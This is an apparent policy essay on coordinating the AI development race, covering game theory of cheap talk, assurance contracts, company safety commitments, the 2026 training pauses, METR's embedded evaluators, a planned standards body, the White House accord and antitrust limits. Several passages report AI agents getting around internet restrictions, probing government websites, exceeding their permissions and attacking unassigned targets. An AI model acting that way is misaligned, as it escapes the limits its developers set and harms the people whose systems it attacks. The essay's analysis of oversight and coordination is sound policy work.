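The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that talking could provide that signal. In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), he described an assurance game in which players have a reason to promise cooperation whether or not they mean to cooperate. The two-developer example has the same property. A developer that plans to show restraint earns 10 if its rival does the same and 1 if the rival races, so it wants the rival to show restraint. A developer that plans to race wants this too, because it earns 8 if the rival shows restraint and 5 if the rival races. Either kind of developer would therefore promise restraint, so the rival learns nothing from the promise.

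Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) distinguishes a promise that its maker would want to keep if others believed it from one that people would make only if they meant it. A promise of restraint in an assurance game meets the first condition, since restraint is the best reply to a rival that restrains, but it doesn't meet the second. Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's argument had force but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

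Non-binding announcements helped people coordinate in a laboratory experiment. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had pairs of people choose between a safe option, which paid 800 points whatever the partner did, and a risky one, which paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Without messages, pairs almost never chose the risky option together. When one player could announce a choice beforehand, a little over half of the pairs did, and when both could, about nine in ten did.

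But that experiment didn't test Aumann's objection, because a player who intended to take the safe 800 had no reason to mislead a partner. Gary Charness tested it in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), with payoffs that rewarded a player for misleading the other. Messages still produced a great deal of cooperation if the sender wrote the message before choosing, but they were much less effective if the sender chose first. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), Clark, Kay and Sefton found that agreements were more fragile when players had Aumann's reason to mislead each other.

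The order matters for developers too. A chief executive who promises restraint before ordering the data centres for the next model is like a player who sends the message first. If she has already signed the contracts and set a release date, her rivals have more reason to suspect that she only wants to slow them down.

There is some reason to expect talk to work among more than two developers. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann (2007) let groups of nine exchange messages in a version of the game in which Van Huyck and colleagues had seen large groups fail, and the groups did much better. However, all the players knew that everyone gained by coordinating. An AI developer that thinks the danger is small may instead be in a prisoner's dilemma. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, 2004) models two countries, each of which might secretly be of a type that always arms.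 Under some conditions, fear of this type makes an arms race certain without talk, but talk can make a race very unlikely if the type is rare enough.

Changing the payoffs can also make a promise more informative. If a developer that raced alone earned only 4, perhaps because customers left, a developer that planned to race would prefer its rival to race too, since it would then earn 5. It would have no reason to promise restraint, so a promise would be good evidence that a developer planned to hold back. A penalty for breaking promises has a similar effect. In the original example, a developer that plans to race gains 3 when its rival believes its promise, so a penalty of more than 3 removes the incentive to lie. If only half the breaches were detected, the penalty would have to be more than 6.

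### Promises that wait for enough signatures

An assurance contract is an agreement that binds nobody until enough parties have signed it. The philosopher David Schmidtz used the term for arrangements to pay for public goods. On Kickstarter, for example, backers pay only if a project reaches its target. A contract among AI developers might require each to pace its development once every other leading developer had signed.

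Suppose the two developers can sign such a contract, a court would enforce it, and both race if either refuses. If B signs, A earns 10 by signing and 5 by refusing. If B refuses, A earns 5 either way. A therefore never loses by signing, however little it trusts B, and the break-even belief drops to zero. This also holds in the prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone earns 11, because the contract removes the option of racing while the other developer restrains itself.

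A developer that expects its rival to refuse still gains nothing by signing, so it might not bother. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed solving this problem by paying those who sign if the contract fails. With a payment of 0.5, even a developer certain that its rival would refuse would get 5.5 by signing, compared with 5 by refusing.

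It is hard to decide how many signatures the contract should require. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force, because several of them have not ratified it. The Paris climate agreement needed only 55 states that together produced 55% of emissions, and it took effect in under a year. In the five-developer example, if one developer races, everyone loses the benefit, so the contract would need all five signatures, and any developer could block it. If the fifth developer were too far behind to matter, four signatures would be enough.

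Without a court to enforce it, the contract solves less of the problem. Its signatures are public, so all the developers can start pacing at the same moment, and in an assurance game each wants to keep pacing if it expects the others to. But by Aumann's argument, a developer that plans to cheat would also sign, because it benefits from the others' restraint either way.

In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) added penalties for cheats to the AI race used in the simulations described earlier. Teams can join an agreement to develop safely or stay out, and only those that join and then break it are sanctioned. They found that voluntary commitments backed by sanctions led to good outcomes in all the short races they considered, whether the other teams or an institution imposed the sanction.

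The payoffs of the short race show roughly how large the penalty must be. Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and have a 50% risk of losing everything. Two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 0.75, so both gain by signing. A signatory that cheats while the other complies earns 1.5, so the penalty must be more than 0.5 to deter it. If a team thinks the other is equally likely to keep or break the agreement, it expects 0.5 from keeping it and 1.125 from breaking it, so the penalty must be more than 0.625.

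At a risk of 20%, two unsafe teams would earn 1.2 each, so neither would sign, and both would develop unsafely without a penalty. Han and colleagues consider this an advantage over punishing all unsafe development, because it doesn't discourage risks that are worthwhile for the teams. But the developers that stay out would be those that think the danger is low or don't count the public's losses, and a voluntary agreement can't bind them.

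Penalties from peers might also be too weak, since an AI developer can criticise a rival that broke a promise but can hardly fine it.

### How well companies have kept their word

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored how far each company's public record showed that it had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

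A company may guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, so these scores probably underestimate how much the companies did. They are a better measure of what rivals could observe. A developer checking whether its competitors were keeping their promises would have found good evidence for only about half of those promises.

Companies went further in the commitments they made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety policy and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its own thresholds. The text doesn't excuse a company from this promise because its rivals are careless, so the clauses about rivals in the companies' own policies don't fit well with it.

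All twelve companies on METR's list had signed in Seoul, and the other eight signatories had no policy on the list. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. Most had therefore kept their promise to publish a policy but left the more demanding promise to stop vague.

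Companies in other industries have behaved similarly. The American chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster of 1984 had damaged its reputation. Members promised to reduce pollution and improve safety, but for years nobody outside checked whether they did, and the trade association didn't expel those that fell short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join to improve their reputation while changing little.

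Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) also found that members' plants polluted more than similar plants outside the programme, by about 16% when weighted for toxicity. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership substantially reduced accidents. Perhaps companies kept the promises that were in their own interest, since an explosion destroys the owner's plant while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If AI developers are similar, they will more reliably keep promises about failures that hurt themselves than promises about risks to everyone else.

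### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 without making it conditional on their rivals.

| Developer | When the public learned | What stopped | Trigger | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 18 | Training of its latest models for release, by reinforcement learning (trial and error), and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities | Two weeks for the training; August 28 for the largest run |
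| Anthropic | August 31 | Cybersecurity tests by outside firms and its riskier training environments | Apparently the break-ins it had disclosed in July | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | By September 25 | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | An agent in training got around internet restrictions on September 20 | No date; when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
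| OpenAI | September 28 | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it had permission to do | No new release date reported |

OpenAI's stated reasons for the August pause concerned its own systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing and that it needed stronger safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that much other work also stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run resumed. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

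A two-week pause probably does little harm to a developer's competitive position. If Gan's assumption about the value of a head start is right, losing two weeks lowers a company's odds of winning the commercial prize against a rival by about 3.5%, and losing three months would lower them by about 20%. OpenAI's new monitoring may be a greater burden in the long run. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, it adds roughly 20% to the computing power a training run needs, and OpenAI has made it mandatory for its most capable runs. With the same hardware, the company could do about a sixth less of this training.

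The September measures were more serious. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the September 20 incident, while the Associated Press linked the pause to the discovery that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also gave up sales of a model it had already built when it shelved the release, which Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That is harder to fake than a promise, because a developer that cared only about winning would have been reluctant to do it.

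It is doubtful that any of these pauses led a rival to pause. Anthropic announced its measures thirteen days after OpenAI did, but it had also had its own incidents, some involving the same contractor as OpenAI's, so the two companies could easily have stopped for the same reason independently. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But he also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down overall.

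Rivals had little chance to join the August pause because OpenAI described the two weeks in the past tense when it announced them. The September pause was still in force when the public learned of it, but Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, with access restricted at first. Google must have trained that model months earlier, so the announcement is weak evidence about whether Google slowed down its next one.

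All these pauses apparently followed an accident or a worrying test result at the company that paused. Anthropic's three commitments about competitors did not obviously require its pause, and OpenAI's clause about careless rivals concerns when to loosen safeguards. A developer whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers has good reasons, including the risk of lawsuits and regulation, to stop and fix them whatever its rivals do. So its rivals can expect it to stop again after the next such accident. They have much less evidence about whether it would hold back a model that had passed its tests while a competitor was about to release one just as good.

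## Common standards, outside evaluators and competition law

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing, so that the option would exist if needed, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

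A day after the statement appeared, 1,224 employees had signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anthropic's Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing them before the government got involved.

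The list of names made it common knowledge that senior people at several rival companies think the industry may need a way to slow down together. An executive who had assumed that her rivals saw no danger, and would therefore race whatever she did, had some reason to reconsider. She had much less reason to expect any of them to hold back, because signing committed them to nothing. Commenting on the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". That belief can also be self-fulfilling if everyone holds it.

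### Amodei's plan and the replies

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower development. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown a large group of agents attacking targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over "the entire internet". He wanted companies to pace development by taking enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming it, but he did not want them to halt training.

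His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step regardless of what others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei thought some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.
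3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind all replied favourably within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but they did not all agree to the same thing.

| Executive | What he accepted | What he refused or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Pacing, and evaluators with employee-like access at OpenAI | He saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption |
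| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay, and a standards body, which he had proposed in July | He said the details needed working through, and his reply promised no embedded evaluators |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | "Dario is right" | He named no policy |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products | Industry-wide coordination on safety standards |

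ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's refusal. Altman and Amodei also seem to mean somewhat different things by pacing. Altman expected development to be slower than it could be because "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. For him, pacing means that a company does the safety work and accepts the resulting delay. Amodei wanted that too, along with a limit on speed itself, which companies would have to agree on.

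David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to get rules that favour them. The test is reasonable, but a sincere company in an assurance game could still fail it, because it would slow down only if it expected its rivals to do the same.

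### Four ways to check on a developer

Four arrangements could give developers more to go on than one another's word.

| Arrangement | What someone observes | Who observes it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-evaluation of 2025 | How a rival's finished models behave in tests | The rival developer | Nothing beyond publication, since nobody promised any result |
| Embedded evaluators | Risk assessments, training, safeguards and incidents inside the company | METR, at Anthropic | METR can publish what it found |
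| Planned standards body | Probably safety tests, incident reports and how companies keep their promises | Accredited auditors, and perhaps the body itself | Undecided |
| White House accord | Whether a company's own controls work | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The committee must see that the company fixes the problem; there is no legal penalty |

In a cross-evaluation in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other already sold, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results on the same day in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with misuse, while o3, which reasons at length before it answers, behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions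 in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and got more wrong.

Publishing on the same day meant that neither company had to report first. But tests of a finished model reveal little about how fast its developer is building the next one. Access to the models also depended on goodwill. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said it would still allow safety tests.

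### Six guests at Anthropic

Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR has to keep the six apart even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

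Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in a few predefined categories, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks they were justified. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

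Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has set up three levels:

| Level | Who has it | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | A narrow question, at present the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | No evaluator named | More information | Without approval, but subject to redactions |
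| Highest | METR | Roughly that of an employee | As at the middle level |

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also working with Anthropic, and Hugging Face was in early talks. Altman had promised similar access at OpenAI, but progress there is less clear.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, from outside the company. In May, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument that the risk from AI automating its research was low, alongside an updated version that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. An outside reviewer of this kind mostly judges the argument the company has written, while an evaluator working inside the company can also ask the people who ran the tests what they left out.

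In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He would judge the scheme by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

He is probably right that six people will miss most single mistakes, but they might notice sustained racing. If they can examine a random fifth of the company's records, they have a 20% chance of finding a breach recorded in one place. If the breach left ten separate traces, their chance of finding at least one is 89%. A developer that races for months leaves many traces because it must order computing power, assign staff and run tests. The calculation is too optimistic if the traces are together in files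 the evaluators can't open.

The limits on access matter because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when rivals learn sooner that one of them has secretly sped up. Anthropic is most reluctant to reveal its computing power, training methods and architecture, which would show how fast it is going. An evaluator could avoid revealing these details by telling rivals only whether a company had kept to an agreed speed. This could sustain mutual restraint only if all the rivals had evaluators and agreed on a speed.

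METR has shown that an outsider can at least estimate the speed of AI development. In November, it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR began this work before the six moved in, and it was separate from theirs. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's conclusions harder to check. He defended the redactions partly on safety grounds, since details of what had sped up the research could help others go faster.

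The finding is awkward for Amodei, who called for slower development while METR was still collecting its evidence. Much of the acceleration came before the essay, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its own advice. But it gives rivals no reason to think that Anthropic has slowed down.

### Who chooses the evaluator?

An evaluator that depends on a company may be tempted to go easy on it. Good evidence of this comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution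 standard, and their factories later polluted less.

Anthropic chose METR, just as the factories had chosen their auditors. Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that part of METR's funding has come from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. That link is indirect, and METR's November report is some evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings.

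Companies may influence METR more through access than through money. An organisation that exists to evaluate the most capable models loses a great deal if a company shuts it out, and it knows this when it words its findings. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that, until companies settle and publish their measures, independent audits would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". A law requiring every leading developer to admit evaluators would reduce this dependence. So would a body that assigned evaluators to developers, as in Gujarat.

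### A standards body modelled on Wall Street

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may create such a body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they were discussing one before Amodei's essay. OpenAI confirmed the work publicly on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

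That was not their original plan. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, relays The Information's account of the change. The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order to create one, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

The body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. A common rule on incidents would be especially useful because in 2026 Google and OpenAI each withheld cases that they said did not need disclosure. The planners had not decided whether the body would test models itself, who could join, or how it would divide the work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.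 They did not expect the standards to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first, though a developer could be covered later if its model were capable enough.

The companies modelled their planned standards authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA gets most of its power from the law. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business, and a federal agency supervises its rules and hears appeals. An AI developer that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models. Unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership, the body could do little about a member that broke its standards beyond announcing the breach.

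### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable.

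The signatories promise four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack into other systems, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. The accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so companies may choose their own.

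Zuckerberg signed the accord two weeks after rejecting industry-wide coordination, and he had not changed his mind much. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies agree to meet to establish standards and best practices, but they don't promise to adopt the same ones, and the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

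It became easier to check on December 3, when officials and the companies set dates. CNA (2026) gives the White House's account:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

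A rival can easily see whether a company has announced an auditor by New Year's Eve, but it will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor is any good. The dates still help with the problem of who moves first, because each of the six companies knows that the others have the same deadline. A company that misses one faces embarrassment, and perhaps a demand from Congress for a law. One that falsely claimed to have the controls could also face ordinary lawsuits for misleading its customers or investors.

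### What rivals may lawfully agree on

Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree on how fast to develop AI than on audits. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, rivals may not make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges presume that some agreements are illegal and won't hear a justification for them, including agreements to fix prices, limit output, divide up customers or rig bids. Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that breaks the law can face criminal fines of $100 million or more, and its executives can face up to ten years in prison. Both may also owe triple damages to anyone they harmed.

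| What rivals do | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Ask the government together for a law | Generally protected, even if the law would hurt competitors |
| Each slow down alone, expecting the others to do the same | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Share information about incidents and security threats | Weighed, and usually acceptable if it leaves out prices and product plans |
| Adopt a common safety test or standard | Weighed, and usually acceptable if the process is fair |
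| Refuse to deal with developers that won't join | Weighed or presumed illegal, depending on the group's power and reasons |
| Agree on a maximum speed or on release dates | At serious risk of being presumed illegal |

Rivals that agree on a safety standard set what a developer must show before it goes ahead. They still compete, because a developer that meets the standard quickly can release its model first. If they agree on a speed limit instead, the faster developer has to wait even if its model is safe. This is close to an agreement to limit output, and a judge could easily treat it as one.

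In 1969, the Justice Department brought an antitrust case over the speed of innovation. It accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment and of deciding together when to install it. The companies accepted a court order that ended the arrangement, without admitting guilt. The case also shows why antitrust enforcers are suspicious of such agreements, since each carmaker saved money if none of them hurried, while the public breathed dirtier air.

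AI developers would answer that their agreement protects the public. The Supreme Court heard a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to compete on price because it feared that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument for a speed limit is nearly the same as the one the Court rejected. In Gan's model, about 90% of the pressure to race came from competition for customers, so an agreement that removed the pressure would work mainly by suppressing competition.

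The developers would have some chance of defending such an agreement. Judges reserve the presumption of illegality for kinds of agreement they know well, and no court has ruled on a limit meant to keep AI under control. A narrow rule, such as a ban on letting AI design its successor without human review, would look more like a standard than a cap on output. But few company lawyers would recommend taking the risk, because the penalties for breaking the law include prison.

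Competition law can also make it risky for companies to create common knowledge of each other's intentions. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter with all their names on it, proposing restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors then imposed similar restrictions. The Supreme Court allowed a judge to infer a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had discussed the proposal with one another. The list of names was important because it let each distributor know that the others had received the same proposal. A public exchange in which one chief executive offers to slow down if his rivals do, and they accept, would help each to trust the others, but a prosecutor could also use it as evidence of a conspiracy.

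Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators carries little of this risk, because letting an auditor in does not limit what a company sells. Companies may therefore need no exemption to begin, as Altman says, but may need the government's help to limit speed, as Amodei says. The White House's approval of the accord does not exempt them from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had tolerated their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court said this gave them no immunity.

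Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, and existing laws offer a few narrower routes. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 for medical supplies. A standards body that is open, balanced and allows appeals can avoid triple damages by notifying the government, but participating companies don't get the same protection. American exemptions wouldn't apply in Europe, where the same developers sell their models.

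Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to any exemption, writing that a small group of "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not set the rules for such an important technology. One answer is to put the limit in a law, which each company would obey without needing an agreement with the others. Amodei (2026) moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing more generally. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents these as a minimum, but thinks that even what Anthropic regards as best practice is "woefully inadequate".

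### Would a speed limit protect the leaders?

Amodei proposed slowing the AI race while his company was leading it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Members of a cartel normally have to worry that customers will recognize what they are doing, but if the leading AI companies agreed to slow down, they could spend less on research, keep their positions, and have the public thank them for it. They would benefit from such an agreement even if AI posed no danger, so their support for one is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

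Rules can also keep newcomers out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A small developer would find it much harder than Anthropic to pay for audits, evaluators and a safety team. Companies that control a standards body can also use it against rivals. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with 230 new members, who voted to keep a rival's plastic conduit out of an influential building code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws could apply to the steel conduit makers.

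How much a speed limit would protect the leaders depends on its design. Suppose the leader's capability is 10 and a follower's is 8, and each could advance by 2 a year. If both may advance by only 1, the follower stays 2 behind for as long as the limit lasts. If the limit instead applies only to developers at a safety threshold that starts at 10 and rises by 1 a year, the follower can advance at full speed and catch up in two years. Smaller developers would also need to pay for evaluators only as they approached the threshold. Because such a rule would help smaller developers compete, the leaders' attitude to it would be a better test of their motives than their support for pacing in general.

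Some evidence counts against the most cynical reading. Anthropic let METR in before any law required it to, and gave up its veto over what METR writes. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei also asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he claims spreads good practices without rules. Mowshowitz mostly likes this, but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. But none of this has yet required Anthropic to give up its lead.

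### China and other developers outside

Companies that slow down could lose ground to those that don't. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they lead by six months and Chinese developers keep going at the same speed, the Americans can delay by at most six months before China catches up. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. If so, companies in democratic countries could only just gain one year without losing their lead.

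He would therefore keep advanced chips from China, to lengthen the lead, while seeking an agreement with its government. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that the two aims conflict. Using Roussel and colleagues' model, the article treats China as a laggard that will race while the leader pauses, and holds that this would change with China's view of the danger, not its supply of chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

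Even willing governments would struggle to verify compliance with a speed limit. The New Indian Express compares such a limit with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei prefers to compare it with the later agreements that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering users' questions. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed suggests that evaluators with inside access can tell more, but China and the United States are unlikely to admit each other's evaluators.

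Amodei replies that governments can start with smaller agreements. They could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and then agree to test models before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder to agree on, and a general slowdown would be hardest. He also argues that a country would lose little of its advantage by slowing from extremely fast to fairly fast development. That is plausible if the slowdown is small compared with the country's lead, but a small slowdown also gains less time.

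Some developers outside China would also be left out. Meta has signed the accord but opposes common standards, and the planned standards body would initially exclude it and most developers of open models. Open models pose a particular difficulty because a developer can't recall one after people have downloaded it. If one of these developers reached the frontier and raced, it could undo the others' restraint. Amodei wrote in September that regulation was the most effective method of pacing because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. US regulation would cover Meta but not developers based in China.
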